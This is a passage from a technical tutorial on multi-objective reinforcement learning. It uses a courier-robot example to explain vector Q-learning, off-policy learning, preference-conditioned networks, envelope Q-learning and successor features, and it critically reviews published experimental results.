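The agent must also know the new rule. If the operator changes the weights without announcing it and the robot sees only the new totals, the robot can find the rule more easily if it has stored the components. For example, a single delivery that earns (1, 0) and now brings a total of 0.5 shows that w has become 0.5.

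### One transition, several policies

Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After a transition to state s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.1. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is a one-step sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the best policy.

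With vectors, there is no maximum until some weights rank them. The robot therefore keeps a separate table Q_w for each weight vector w that it wants to prepare for. It uses w to choose the next action, then updates with that action's whole vector:

a* = the action a′ with the highest w·Q_w(s′, a′)

Q_w(s, a) ← Q_w(s, a) + α[r + γ Q_w(s′, a*) − Q_w(s, a)]

Taking the weighted sum of both sides gives ordinary Q-learning with the scalar reward w·r. The scores in a table therefore converge under the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning, but the vectors used to compute them may not converge. At w = 2/3, where the courier's policies A and B tie, the estimated vector can move between (10, 0) and (7, 6) without changing the score.

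Suppose the robot delivers a parcel, which earns (1, 0), and reaches a junction where it can drive on fast or slowly. It has a table for each of two weight vectors, and both tables currently list the value of driving fast from there as (4, 1) and of driving slowly as (1, 5). With γ = 0.9, this transition gives a different target for each weight vector.

| Weights | Score of driving fast | Score of driving slowly | Action used in the target | Target |
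|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 3.4 | 1.8 | fast | (1, 0) + 0.9 × (4, 1) = (4.6, 0.9) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.6 | 4.2 | slow | (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 5) = (1.9, 4.5) |

If both tables held (3, 2) for the step that led to the junction and α is 0.1, the estimate becomes (3.16, 1.89) for the parcel-minded weights and (2.89, 2.25) for the battery-minded weights. Neither update uses the direction the robot actually drives at the junction.

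The weights have to select one whole vector. Taking the best value for each objective separately would give (4, 5) at the junction and a target of (4.6, 4.5). No policy can achieve these values, since the robot would have to drive both fast and slowly.

### Why on-policy methods need a correction

SARSA, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. If the robot is acting on the weights (0.8, 0.2) and continues driving fast, SARSA's target is (4.6, 0.9) for every table. In the table for the policy that prioritizes saving battery, this target is the value of making the delivery and then following the robot's current policy instead. The robot learns an accurate value vector for its current policy, which it can rescore under any weights, but it doesn't learn the value of a different policy.

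The same problem arises for any method that learns from the rewards of a whole run, because the run reflects all the choices of the policy that produced it. Importance weighting corrects for this. If b is the policy that gathered the data and π is the one to learn about, the robot multiplies the run's return by

ρ = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

where π(a|s) is the probability that π chooses action a in state s. Runs that would be more common under π count for more, and runs that would be rarer count for less. The average of the weighted returns is then correct for π, provided that b sometimes takes every action that π might take. One factor ρ serves the whole vector, since the objectives share the same actions.

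Because ρ is a product, its variance can grow quickly with the length of a run. Suppose b drives fast or slowly with equal probability at every junction, and π drives slowly 80% of the time. Each junction contributes a factor of 1.6 if b drives slowly and 0.4 if it drives fast. The factors average 1 and their squares average 1.36, so the variance of ρ is 1.36¹⁰ − 1, or about 21, after ten junctions and about 468 after twenty. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 recorded runs with ten junctions give an estimate about as precise as 46 runs of π itself would, and 1,000 runs with twenty junctions are equivalent to about two.

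The robot can cap large values of ρ, which reduces the variance but biases the result. One-step Q-learning avoids the product. It updates the value of an action the robot took, so it doesn't need the probability of taking that action. It uses the estimate for s′ in place of everything that follows. Using an estimate this way is called bootstrapping.

### What the experience must contain

Even with an off-policy method, the robot needs transitions for every state and action that a policy would produce to learn that policy's value without guessing. With table-based Q-learning, the robot must keep trying every action in every state to be sure of finding the best policy for a given set of weights.

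With bootstrapping, the robot can learn about a policy without having followed it from start to finish. Suppose it normally drives fast but chooses slow driving at random on 2.5% of streets. The probability that it drives slowly on ten streets in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁶. But over 1,000 shifts it drives slowly on each street about 25 times, and Q-learning can combine these fragments to estimate the value of a slow shift.

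Joining fragments in this way fails when a policy leads to states that none of the fragments include. For example, a robot that drives slowly all morning still has a nearly full battery at noon. If the state includes the battery level, a robot that drives slowly only on an occasional street never reaches that state, so it has no data on what it could do from there. Occasional random actions therefore prepare an agent poorly for policies that differ from its current one over long periods.

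The agent can prepare better by occasionally following another policy for a whole shift. The operator can calculate the resulting loss. At w = 0.8, replacing A with B on one shift in twenty loses an average of 0.06 points per shift, and replacing it with D loses 0.3. Learning a prepared set during normal service therefore loses few points for preferences near the current one and more for remote ones.

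In some environments, an agent can't learn from a single stream whatever it does. If the robot drives into a canal and nobody fetches it, it learns nothing more about the streets. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *On Convergence Of Average-reward Off-policy Control Algorithms In Weakly Communicating Mdps*, identify the most general class of decision processes that an agent can solve from one stream. In these processes, the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. They prove that two off-policy variants of Q-learning for average reward per step converge throughout this class. Getting stuck is less of a risk for the courier because each shift starts again at the depot, so most mistakes affect only that shift.

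### Instability with neural networks

When estimates are stored in a table, changing one doesn't affect the others. A neural network shares its parameters among many states, so updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Combined with bootstrapping and off-policy data, this can make the estimates grow without limit.

An example with a single parameter θ shows how. Suppose the robot is evaluating a policy that always drives slowly. It estimates the value of driving slowly as θ on a short street and 2θ on a long street. The short street leads to the long one, and then the run ends. Neither street earns any reward, so the correct value of θ is 0.

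An update from the short street has the target 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, which is 0.8θ above the current estimate of θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises θ to 1.08θ. After 100 such updates, θ is about 2,200 times its starting value. An update from the long street has a target of 0 and an estimate of 2θ, so it shrinks θ to 0.6 times its value.

A robot that always drove slowly would take the long street after every short one, and its estimates would settle at 0. But a robot that usually speeds up on the long street gets few transitions for driving slowly there. With seven updates from the short street for each one from the long street, θ grows by about 3% each round.

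Removing any one of the ingredients would prevent this. With a table, the two streets would have separate values. With the complete return, the target would be 0 and involve no bootstrapping. With on-policy data, there would be enough updates from the long street. The problem is particularly relevant to an agent that learns eleven policies from one stream, because at any moment it is learning at least ten of them off-policy.

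Divergence can be avoided. Many deep learning agents slow the feedback by computing their targets with an older copy of the network, which they refresh only occasionally. Gathering data under varied utility weights also helps. But a replay buffer filled under old weights can still hold the wrong mixture of experience, and methods that condition a network on the weights have to address this.

### Training policies one after another or together

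Researchers distinguish between outer-loop and inner-loop methods. An outer-loop method, such as optimistic linear support, runs an ordinary single-objective learner for one weight vector, stores the resulting policy and moves on to the next weights. In a doctoral thesis, Ropke (2026) also uses decomposition to connect single-objective and multi-objective reinforcement learning. An inner-loop method changes the learner so that it improves many policies during the same run.

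*Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) presents an inner-loop routing algorithm that learns a separate Q-table for each of several preferences in parallel. Convex hull value iteration, from *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (2008), is also an inner-loop method, but it doesn't need a list of preferences in advance.

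Suppose the courier prepares for 11 weight vectors and needs a million steps to learn one policy. An outer loop that learns each policy from scratch takes 11 million steps in the streets. An inner loop may take only one million, with 11 updates per step. This saves a physical robot a lot of time, because driving is much slower than computing.

The saving depends on whether the data suits all 11 policies. In an outer loop, the robot gathers experience for each policy by following that policy or a similar one, so coverage is much less of a problem and the off-policy mismatch is smaller. The designer can also use any existing single-objective algorithm and keep any guarantees it has. An inner loop depends more on exploration, since its million steps have to include both fast and slow driving.

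The contrast is less sharp if the robot stores vector rewards. An outer-loop learner can then relabel the transitions from earlier runs and begin each new policy with a full buffer. It can also start from the parameters of a policy with similar weights. An inner-loop learner can change the weights it follows from one shift to the next. Both then share experience across policies while collecting some data under each one, so it is more useful to compare them by how many new steps each additional policy needs.

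If a robot already in service uses an outer loop, its operator gets worse service while it trains for weights that nobody currently holds, and the step count doesn't include this loss. An inner loop can follow the current best policy on most shifts while learning about the other policies.

### Storing policies as the weights change

The first study of changing weights, by Natarajan and Tadepalli in 2005, took a middle course. Their agent learns one policy at a time, like an outer-loop method, but it learns a new policy only when the weights change, and it starts from what it has already learned.

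Earlier work on several criteria mostly kept the ranking of outcomes fixed. In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari compared value vectors using an ordering fixed in advance. They also described the dilemma of an ass between two plates of food. In Natarajan and Tadepalli's version of this dilemma, the importance of the objectives changes over time.

They measured a policy by its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The agent stores each policy with its vector of average rewards and responds to new weights as follows:

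1. It computes the weighted sum of each stored vector and picks the policy with the highest score.
2. It starts learning from that policy's values instead of from nothing.
3. If learning leads to a better policy for the new weights, it adds this policy to the store.

Suppose the courier has learned only A when the operator lowers w from 0.8 to 0.5. It starts from A, which now scores 5.0, learns B, which scores 6.5, and stores it. If w later rises to 0.6, B scores 6.6 and A scores 6.0, so the courier starts from B. It doesn't yet know that B is already the best policy at this w, but the best score is a convex function of w, which limits how much more it could gain. If the best scores are 6.5 at w = 0.5 and 8.0 at w = 0.8, the best score at w = 0.6 is at most 7.0, so more learning can add at most 0.4.

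How soon the stored policies cover later changes depends on how the weights are distributed. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely for the courier and learning always finds the best policy, the chance that the next change needs a policy that isn't stored yet is 66% after one weight, 13% after five and 2% after ten. With a hundred policies, each best for 1% of the weights, the chance would still be 90% after ten weights. The robot would then have to learn often, although many of the missing policies would be only slightly better than ones it already had.

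Starting from the best stored policy can also mislead the agent. When w falls to 0.2, the courier starts from B, which scores 6.2, although D would score 8.0. If it explores only small variations of B, it may never discover that D is better.

With this method, the agent also performs poorly just after a change that needs a new policy. This matters in network routing, which was Natarajan and Tadepalli's other task. Vaishnav and colleagues returned to it twenty years later. Their networks of small connected devices have to deliver packets reliably, keep delays short and save battery. Routine monitoring calls for saving energy, but an emergency alert needs reliable delivery at once. An alert may be over before the agent has learned how to route it, so there is good reason to train the tables in parallel beforehand.

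### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, an agent can't gather new experience and must learn from a log that others have recorded. Researchers have begun to extend multi-policy methods to this setting. For example, the front-tracking method of Zhao, Che and colleagues has both online and offline versions.

Silver and colleagues argue that offline learning from a fixed dataset may be enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. For a multi-policy learner, this limit applies separately to each set of weights, so the same log may be ample for one operator's weights and almost useless for another's.

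Errors about actions missing from the log can stay hidden until the weights change. In the earlier junction example, driving fast is worth (4, 1). If the log contains no slow driving from there, the network might estimate the value of driving slowly as (1, 5) when it is really (1, 1). With weights (0.8, 0.2), this wrong estimate scores 1.8 against 3.4 for driving fast, so the robot still drives fast. With weights (0.2, 0.8), it scores 4.2 against 1.6, so the robot drives slowly, which is really worth only 1.0. A robot that can still explore would discover the mistake by driving slowly once, but an offline learner would be deployed with it uncorrected.

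The usual protection is to keep the learned policy close to the actions in the log. But if the log comes from a robot that always followed A, this pulls every policy towards A, including the one for an operator who cares only about battery. Logs from robots with varied priorities are much more useful, if they record the separate rewards or enough detail to reconstruct them.

Some medical trials come close to this ideal. In a sequential randomised trial, doctors assign a treatment at random, observe how the patient responds and then randomise again. Researchers already use reinforcement learning to analyse such trials, and the same data can help find plans for patients who weigh symptom relief against side effects differently. If there are two stages with two equally likely treatments at each, any fixed plan matches the treatments given to about a quarter of the patients, and the importance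 weights for those patients are only 4. The weights are the same whether the plan is for patients who mainly want relief or those who mainly fear side effects.

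## One network that takes the preferences as an input

A courier robot that keeps a separate table for each weight vector soon runs out of memory. With ten objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, it would need 92,378 tables. A single conditioned network replaces them all. It takes the state s and the weights w as inputs and computes a value vector Q(s, a; w) for each action a. The robot then takes the action whose vector scores highest under w. If the operator lowers the weight on parcels from 0.8 to 0.5, the robot gives the network 0.5 as the input for that weight from then on.

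Storage no longer grows with the number of weight vectors, and policies can share what the network learns. For example, driving fast drains the battery whatever the operator wants, so the robot doesn't have to learn this separately for each w. The network also produces a policy for weights it never trained on, but the quality of that policy depends on how well the network interpolates.

### Weights outside the training set

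Suppose the courier trains only at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. The best policies there are D, with the value vector (0, 10), and A, with (10, 0). At w = 0.5 both score 5.0, while B, with (7, 6), would score 6.5. But B was not the best policy at either training weight, and blending the vectors of A and D cannot produce B's. Using a conditioned network on new weights therefore assumes that the training weights were dense enough for the network to learn every policy it will need.

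The courier would meet this condition if it trained at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If it learned the best policy at each of these weights and always followed the policy for the nearest one, its regret would never exceed 0.15. A network has no such guarantee, because its estimates between training weights may be wrong.

The function the network has to learn also has jumps. At w = 2/3, the courier's best value vector jumps from (7, 6) to (10, 0), although the best score changes continuously. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) prove that there are no such jumps for a non-linear utility function that depends mostly on the objective furthest from its ideal value. Each preference then has exactly one best return vector, which changes gradually with the preference. The proof covers problems with finitely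 many states and actions and excludes extreme preferences. It makes interpolation more reasonable in that setting, but it doesn't show that a trained network interpolates accurately.

### Training on current and past weights

Abels and colleagues designed their conditioned network for an agent that learns while in use. They judge the agent by its total regret, so time spent preparing for preference weights that nobody currently holds counts against it. The agent has to adapt quickly to new weights without forgetting the policies it learned for old ones.

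For each transition drawn from the replay buffer, they train the network on two weight vectors, the current w and a w′ drawn at random from those the agent has met before:

loss = ½ |y(w) − Q(s, a; w)| + ½ |y(w′) − Q(s, a; w′)|

The target y(w) is the vector Q-learning target, with the network's values in place of the table for w. If the courier's operator has just changed w to 0.5, each stored step corrects the estimates at 0.5 and at another weight, such as 0.8. Training on the same step under two weight vectors also pushes the network to use its weight input, since the same state and action can have different values under each.

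### Diverse Experience Replay

The loss cannot help if the buffer lacks suitable experience. A standard replay buffer discards its oldest transitions first, so it fills up with transitions collected under recent preferences. A larger buffer only delays this, and the useful transitions may be a tiny fraction of what it holds.

Diverse Experience Replay reserves half of the buffer for varied experience. New transitions enter the other half. When that half is full, the method removes its oldest trajectory (the whole sequence of steps in an episode) and considers it for the diverse half. It measures how isolated each trajectory's return vector is by its crowding distance, which is the sum of the gaps between the vector's two neighbours on each objective. Trajectories at the extremes always stay.

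Suppose the diverse half is full with four shifts, whose returns are (10, 0), (9, 1), (7, 6) and (0, 10), and a new shift with returns (4, 7) arrives. The new shift has a crowding distance of 7 + 4 = 11, the same as (7, 6), while (9, 1) has 3 + 6 = 9, so the robot deletes (9, 1) and keeps the new shift.

Abels and colleagues keep whole trajectories because a reward often depends on a long chain of earlier actions. If the buffer contained the delivery but not the drive that led to it, the agent couldn't pass the value of the delivery back to the depot. But the method selects for unusual returns, which aren't always good. The buffer would also keep a shift in which the courier achieves nothing, because that return is extreme too.

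### Minecart and two schedules of change

To test the method, Abels and colleagues built Minecart, a simulation in which the agent sees only images. A cart starts at a base, drives to one of five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. It can accelerate, brake, turn left or right, mine or do nothing. The three reward components are the amounts sold of each ore and the fuel used. The cart holds 1.5 units, so low-priced ore takes up space that valuable ore could fill. Depending on the weights, the best policy is to stay at the base or to visit one of three mines, quickly or slowly, which makes seven policies in all.

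The schedule of rare changes replaces the weights with a new random vector every 50,000 steps. The schedule of regular changes moves the weights steadily towards a random target over ten episodes, then towards another. The plain baseline is a single network with no weight input that keeps training on the current weights. The separate networks follow Natarajan and Tadepalli's approach, with one network stored per useful policy and each new network starting as a copy of the best stored one. The table shows the mean regret per episode over ten runs.

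| Method | Rare changes, standard replay | Rare changes, diverse replay | Regular changes, standard replay | Regular changes, diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Separate networks | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Conditioned, current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Conditioned, random past weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.287 |

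When preferences change rarely, the conditioned network needs the diverse buffer and a loss that covers both the current weights and random past weights. Training only on the current weights with a standard buffer gives a regret of 0.347, worse than the plain baseline, because the network overfits to one preference for 50,000 steps and forgets the others. Training only on random past weights makes the network slow to learn the new policy.

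When the preference weights change regularly, the separate networks do worse than a single network that ignores the weights. Each trains too briefly to predict its own value accurately, yet the agent uses these predictions to decide which networks to keep and copy. If an old network predicts a score of 9 for a policy that earns 5, and a newer network correctly predicts 6.5 for its own, the agent discards the newer, better network and builds on the old one. The conditioned network avoids this problem because the agent has no stored networks to choose between and keeps training the same parameters whenever the weights change.

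Under regular weight changes, diverse replay lowers the conditioned network's regret only from 0.222 to 0.219, because the weights vary so much that even a standard buffer contains experience gathered under many preferences.

Given enough time, separate networks work as well as the conditioned network, which mainly reaches that performance sooner. Over the last 250,000 steps with rare changes in the preference weights and diverse replay, the separate networks had a regret of 0.063 and the conditioned network 0.068, a difference that Abels and colleagues call insignificant. Their conclusion that the conditioned network dominates all the other algorithms is therefore slightly too strong. With regular changes, training on the current preference weights alone did as well as the full loss in Minecart. It did worse in Deep Sea Treasure, a simpler task that trades off the value of a treasure against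 the time a submarine needs to reach it, with a regret of 0.040 against 0.029 for the full loss.

The conditioned network's regret under rare changes was 0.253 with Diverse Experience Replay, which keeps whole trajectories, and 0.414 when the buffer kept single transitions with unusual actions. This suggests that keeping whole trajectories helps, but the two methods also measure diversity differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

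The experimenters drew the weights from a continuous range, so nearly every weight vector was new to the agent. The low regret under regular changes suggests that the network generalises to nearby weights, but the agent also kept learning after each change, which may explain some of the low regret.

### Envelope Q-learning

The network of Abels and colleagues computes its target for w only from the values it has listed under w. Yang and colleagues object that this wastes knowledge. The network may already have found a good policy while training on other weights w′, and the update ignores it. Their envelope Q-learning searches over both actions and weights:

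y(w) = r + γQ(s′, a*; w*), where a* and w* maximise w·Q(s′, a′; w′) over all a′ and w′

The envelope update still scores vectors with the current weights w, but it can use a vector from any entry. Suppose the courier delivers a parcel, which earns (1, 0), and reaches a junction. For equal weights, the network estimates (3, 1) for driving fast and (1, 2) for driving slowly. For weights that favor saving battery, it has already learned that driving slowly can yield (1, 5). With γ = 0.9, the ordinary update uses (3, 1) and gets a target of (3.7, 0.9), which scores 2.3. The envelope update uses (1, 5) and gets (1.9, 4.5), which scores 3.2, so the estimate for equal weights benefits from what the network learned for other weights.

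If the network overestimates a vector under one set of weights, the same search may spread that mistake to many other sets. Searching over all possible weights is infeasible, so the algorithm searches over a random sample of them.

#### The convergence result

Yang and colleagues prove that the update leads to the right values if the agent applies it exactly. They measure the distance between two sets of value vectors by scoring the vectors listed under each w with that w and comparing the scores. They state that the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two sets by at least the factor γ. So repeating the update should lead to the best achievable score for every w. As in vector Q-learning with tables, the vectors themselves may still differ where two policies tie.

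The contraction does not hold for every pair of sets. In a problem with one state and one action, two sets can differ only in the entry for equal weights, which is (3, 0) in one and (0, 3) in the other, with all other entries zero. Both vectors score 1.5 under equal weights, so the distance between the sets is zero. But for an operator who cares only about parcels, the update can use a score of 3 from the first set and only 0 from the second. With γ = 0.9, the results differ by 2.7.

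The conclusion still holds under a different measure of progress. Let U(s, a; w) be the highest score under w among the vectors stored for s and a. One envelope update changes U exactly as an ordinary Bellman update would for the scalar reward w·r, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the largest error in U starts at 10 and γ is 0.9, the error is below 0.1 after 44 updates.

A neural network doesn't apply the update exactly, since each training step changes the estimates for all states and preference weights at once. Yang and colleagues show that if the network always stays within ε of the exact update, its final error is at most ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.98, which Abels and colleagues used in Minecart, the bound is 50ε. The condition has to hold for every state, action and weight vector, and gradient descent on samples doesn't ensure it. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm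 has the right target, but doesn't guarantee that a trained network will reach it.

#### A loss in two parts

Yang and colleagues train the network with two losses, one on the vectors and one on the scores:

loss = (1 − λ) ‖y − Q(s, a; w)‖² + λ |w·y − w·Q(s, a; w)|

During training, λ rises slowly from 0 to 1. The vector loss keeps the predictions close to returns that the agent could obtain, but it is hard to minimise on its own because the best vector jumps between separate solutions. When the courier's policies A and B have equal scores, the target switches between them, so the vector loss keeps changing while the score loss stays steady.

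Starting with the score loss would be risky. At w = 0.8, a prediction of (8, 8) has the same score as A's true vector of (10, 0), so the score loss would not correct it. No policy achieves (8, 8), yet the envelope update could use it for w = 0.5, where it seems to score 8 and the best real policy scores 6.5. Starting with the vector loss makes such errors less likely.

#### Results on four domains

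Yang and colleagues mainly compared their method with a conditioned network that lacks the envelope update. They describe this network as equivalent to the method of Abels and colleagues with diverse replay. They drew the test preferences at random and averaged the results over five runs.

| Domain | Measure | Without envelope update | With envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Coverage ratio | 0.989 | 0.994 |
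| Fruit tree | Coverage ratio | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit tree | Average shortfall in utility | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Restaurant dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

In the fruit tree, the agent chooses left or right six times to reach one of 64 fruits, each with its own mixture of six nutrients. Every fruit is the best choice for some weighting of the nutrients, so the network must represent 64 policies. In the dialogue task, the agent books restaurants and weighs success against brevity. The Super Mario game has five objectives, such as moving forward, collecting coins and staying alive.

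The evidence is clearest for the fruit tree, whose exact optimum is known, and less certain for the two larger domains. In Super Mario the average doubled, but the standard deviations were 77.7 and 146.9. Yang and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for both domains. A two-sided t-test on the published means and deviations gives about 0.07 for Super Mario and 0.09 for the dialogues, so their claim depends on a one-sided test. Both methods also got worse when the tree grew to 128 fruits.

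The "unseen" preferences in these tests are new draws from the range used in training. The results are therefore evidence that the network can interpolate within that range, but they don't show what happens if the operator's weights fall outside it.

### Q-Pensieve and continuous control

A courier that can choose any speed has infinitely many possible actions, so a network cannot list a value for each one. Methods for such problems usually train two networks, one that estimates values and one that outputs an action. Both can take the preference weights as an input.

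*Q-Pensieve* (Hung, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the envelope idea by also using snapshots of the value network from earlier in training. When the agent improves its policy for w, it scores actions with the current network and the snapshots, under w and four other random weight vectors, and uses the highest score. Snapshots require no new experience and may preserve a good policy that the current network has lost, but they may also preserve an overestimate that later training has corrected. The convergence proof covers tables with exact values, where such overestimates can't occur. In the experiments, storing four networks was enough to improve results.

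Hung and colleagues trained their method, Q-Pensieve, and the conditioned network with diverse replay for 1.5 million steps each on ten tasks, most of which involved simulated robots. Q-Pensieve had the higher average utility in all ten. On a two-objective task with a four-legged robot, it scored 1,404 and the conditioned network scored 368. Part of this lead may come from the underlying learning algorithm, because they had to adapt the older method to continuous actions and built it on a different algorithm from their own. Q-Pensieve also did better than a version of itself without snapshots, which is a fairer comparison.

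*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines why conditioned networks often end up with too few distinct behaviours. It measures how often the objectives push the network's parameters in opposing directions, which happened in 36% to 53% of training steps in its continuous-control benchmarks. Opposing signals partly cancel when they are combined. Suppose an action brings 3 more parcels than expected but uses 2 more units of battery. At equal weights, the combined signal is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is weaker than either part.

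D³PO keeps the objectives separate for longer. It builds on PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. D³PO applies this limit to each objective separately before combining the objectives using the preference weights. Another loss term penalises the network if its behaviour under two nearby sets of preference weights differs too little or too much for the distance between those sets.

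A weak signal is sometimes appropriate, because an operator has little reason to prefer an action whose gains and losses nearly cancel. Without PPO's limit and the rescaling of each objective, weighting early or late would give the same update, so the benefit of late weighting must come from how these steps treat each objective. That benefit has to be shown by experiment, and the evidence for it is good. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed either late weighting or the diversity term, the policies for a simulated humanoid collapsed to a single solution.

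Every method had the same number of interactions, 5 million for continuous control. With two objectives, D³PO's expected utility was 398 on the four-legged robot, against 216 for the best competitor, and 556 on the humanoid, against 367. On a building task with nine objectives, three of the five competitors hadn't finished after five days. D³PO scored 3,500 there and the best competitor 3,440, so the single network could handle many objectives, but its lead in utility was small.

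Because PPO learns on-policy, D³PO cannot reuse a step from one preference to train another, unlike the methods with a replay buffer. It shares knowledge between preferences only through the network's parameters. *PCHC* (2026) also conditions a PPO policy on the preference weights, to control a humanoid robot, and identifies accurate value estimation under changing preferences as a key difficulty. It separates the rewards for essential parts of the task from those the user may trade off, so that no choice of weights can disable the essential rewards.

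### Compared with policies trained for one set of weights

The utility a user loses by relying on one network ranges from 0.6% on average in the fruit tree to more than a quarter in a complex game.

Hung and colleagues made the most direct comparison. On two-objective robot tasks, they trained 19 separate policies for weights from 0.05 to 0.95, with 1.5 million steps for each. Q-Pensieve used 1.5 million steps in total and achieved comparable or better returns. A single network should not be able to beat the best policy for each weight vector, so some of the 19 policies must have been poor. Hung and colleagues found that ordinary training sometimes got stuck, and that switching a stuck policy to updates based on Q-Pensieve's snapshots helped it improve again. The experiment shows that one network can match specialists as people actually train them, with a nineteenth of the experience, but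 not how close it comes to the best possible policy for each weight vector.

Sharing one network also helps when the total number of training steps is fixed. Ambadkar and colleagues report that D³PO then outperforms ensembles of 200 networks. If 200 networks divided 5 million steps equally, each would get only 25,000. This comparison is fair for an operator who can collect little experience, but it provides little evidence about specialists trained for 5 million steps each.

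*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* gives the least favourable evidence. It compares a conditioned PPO network with an ordinary PPO policy that was trained for equal weights and ignores the user's preferences. In a multiplayer battle game, the ordinary policy still had the higher expected utility across 30 weight vectors, at 2.31 to the conditioned network's 1.69. A set of true specialists would score at least as well as the ordinary policy, so the conditioned network fell at least 27% short of them. In Snake the two were nearly level, at 1.99 and 1.97, and in Tetris the conditioned network scored higher, at 5.82 to 5.68.

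The selection of runs may have exaggerated the gap. For each method, the experimenters kept the best of 30 training runs, judged partly by return at equal weights, which the ordinary policy was trained to maximize. However, expected utility can overstate the conditioned network's performance, because it scores each preference by the best outcome found under any weights, even if the network would have produced a different outcome when given that preference.

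The paper therefore also measures whether raising the weight on an objective raises its return, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the battle game, the correlation for destroying towers was 0.06, so changing that weight had almost no consistent effect on its return. For one of the rewards in Snake, the correlation was −0.66, so raising its weight generally lowered its return.

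## Recombining stored policies for a new reward

A conditioned network produces policies for new weights by interpolation. An agent that stores separate policies can instead calculate how much reward each would get under the new weights, then combine parts of several in a single run. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced the two tools for this, successor features and generalised policy improvement.

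### Successor features

Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of d features of that step:

r(s, a, s′) = w·φ(s, a, s′)

The features φ describe what happened, such as a delivery or a saved unit of battery, and the weights w give the value of each. Putting this into the definition of a policy's Q-value gives

Q(s, a) = E[w·φ₁ + γw·φ₂ + γ²w·φ₃ + …] = w·E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] = w·ψ(s, a)

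The weights w stay the same throughout the run, so they can be moved outside the expectation. This leaves the policy's successor features, a vector ψ(s, a) whose entries are each the expected discounted sum of one feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Since ψ doesn't depend on w, the agent can evaluate an old policy under a new reward with a single dot product of ψ and the new w. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods vary. The successor features describe the output, and w contains the current prices.

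Successor features generalise Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which records the expected discounted number of visits to each state. They satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so the agent can learn them with the same off-policy methods it uses for Q-values.

If the features are the objectives, ψ(s, a) is the vector-valued Q-value of the earlier sections, and its average over starting states is the policy's value vector. Any algorithm that learns successor features can therefore learn vector-valued Q-values, and vice versa. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva point out this equivalence in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, and note that researchers had mostly studied successor features and multi-objective reinforcement learning separately.

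Barreto and colleagues say it is not restrictive to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, because one of the features could be the reward itself. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) adds that this holds only while the features are unconstrained. A designer can't include a reward that nobody has thought of yet, so the assumption does restrict future rewards. For example, if a courier robot's only feature is the number of battery units saved, no weight on that feature can represent a fine for ending the shift below 20% charge, because the fine is not proportional to the number of units saved.

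An agent can learn its features from data, but their weights are then hard to set by hand. An operator can set the weight on parcels to 0.5, but doesn't know what weight to give the seventh output of a neural network. The agent therefore has to estimate the weights w from examples of the new reward. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes the usual method, a linear regression that finds the weights that minimize the squared error of the predicted rewards. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, notes that successor features are also harder to learn if the features keep changing during training, because the learning targets change with them.

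### Generalised policy improvement

The simplest way to use the new scores is to follow the best stored policy for the whole shift. Generalised policy improvement chooses again in every state. For each available action, the agent scores taking that action and then following each stored policy. It takes the action with the highest score under any of them:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ w·ψᵢ(s, a)

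If the Q-values are exact, this policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. To see why, let Qmax(s, a) be the highest Q-value of action a in state s under any stored policy. For each stored policy πᵢ, the Bellman equation gives

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))] ≤ E[r + γQmax(s′, π(s′))]

because π picks the action with the highest Qmax in s′. This is true for every i, so Qmax(s, a) is also at most the right-hand side. The same inequality applies to the Qmax on the right. Each time we substitute it, we add one more reward earned by π and push the remaining Qmax term one step further into the future, where the discount shrinks it towards zero. In the limit only the return of π is left, so Qmax(s, a) is at most the Q-value of π.

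Errors in the stored Q-values weaken the guarantee. If each is within ε of its true value, the new policy can fall short of the best stored one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε for γ = 0.95. Taking a maximum also favours overestimated Q-values. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by continuing to train whichever stored policy has the highest Q-value in the current state.

### The courier with two stored policies

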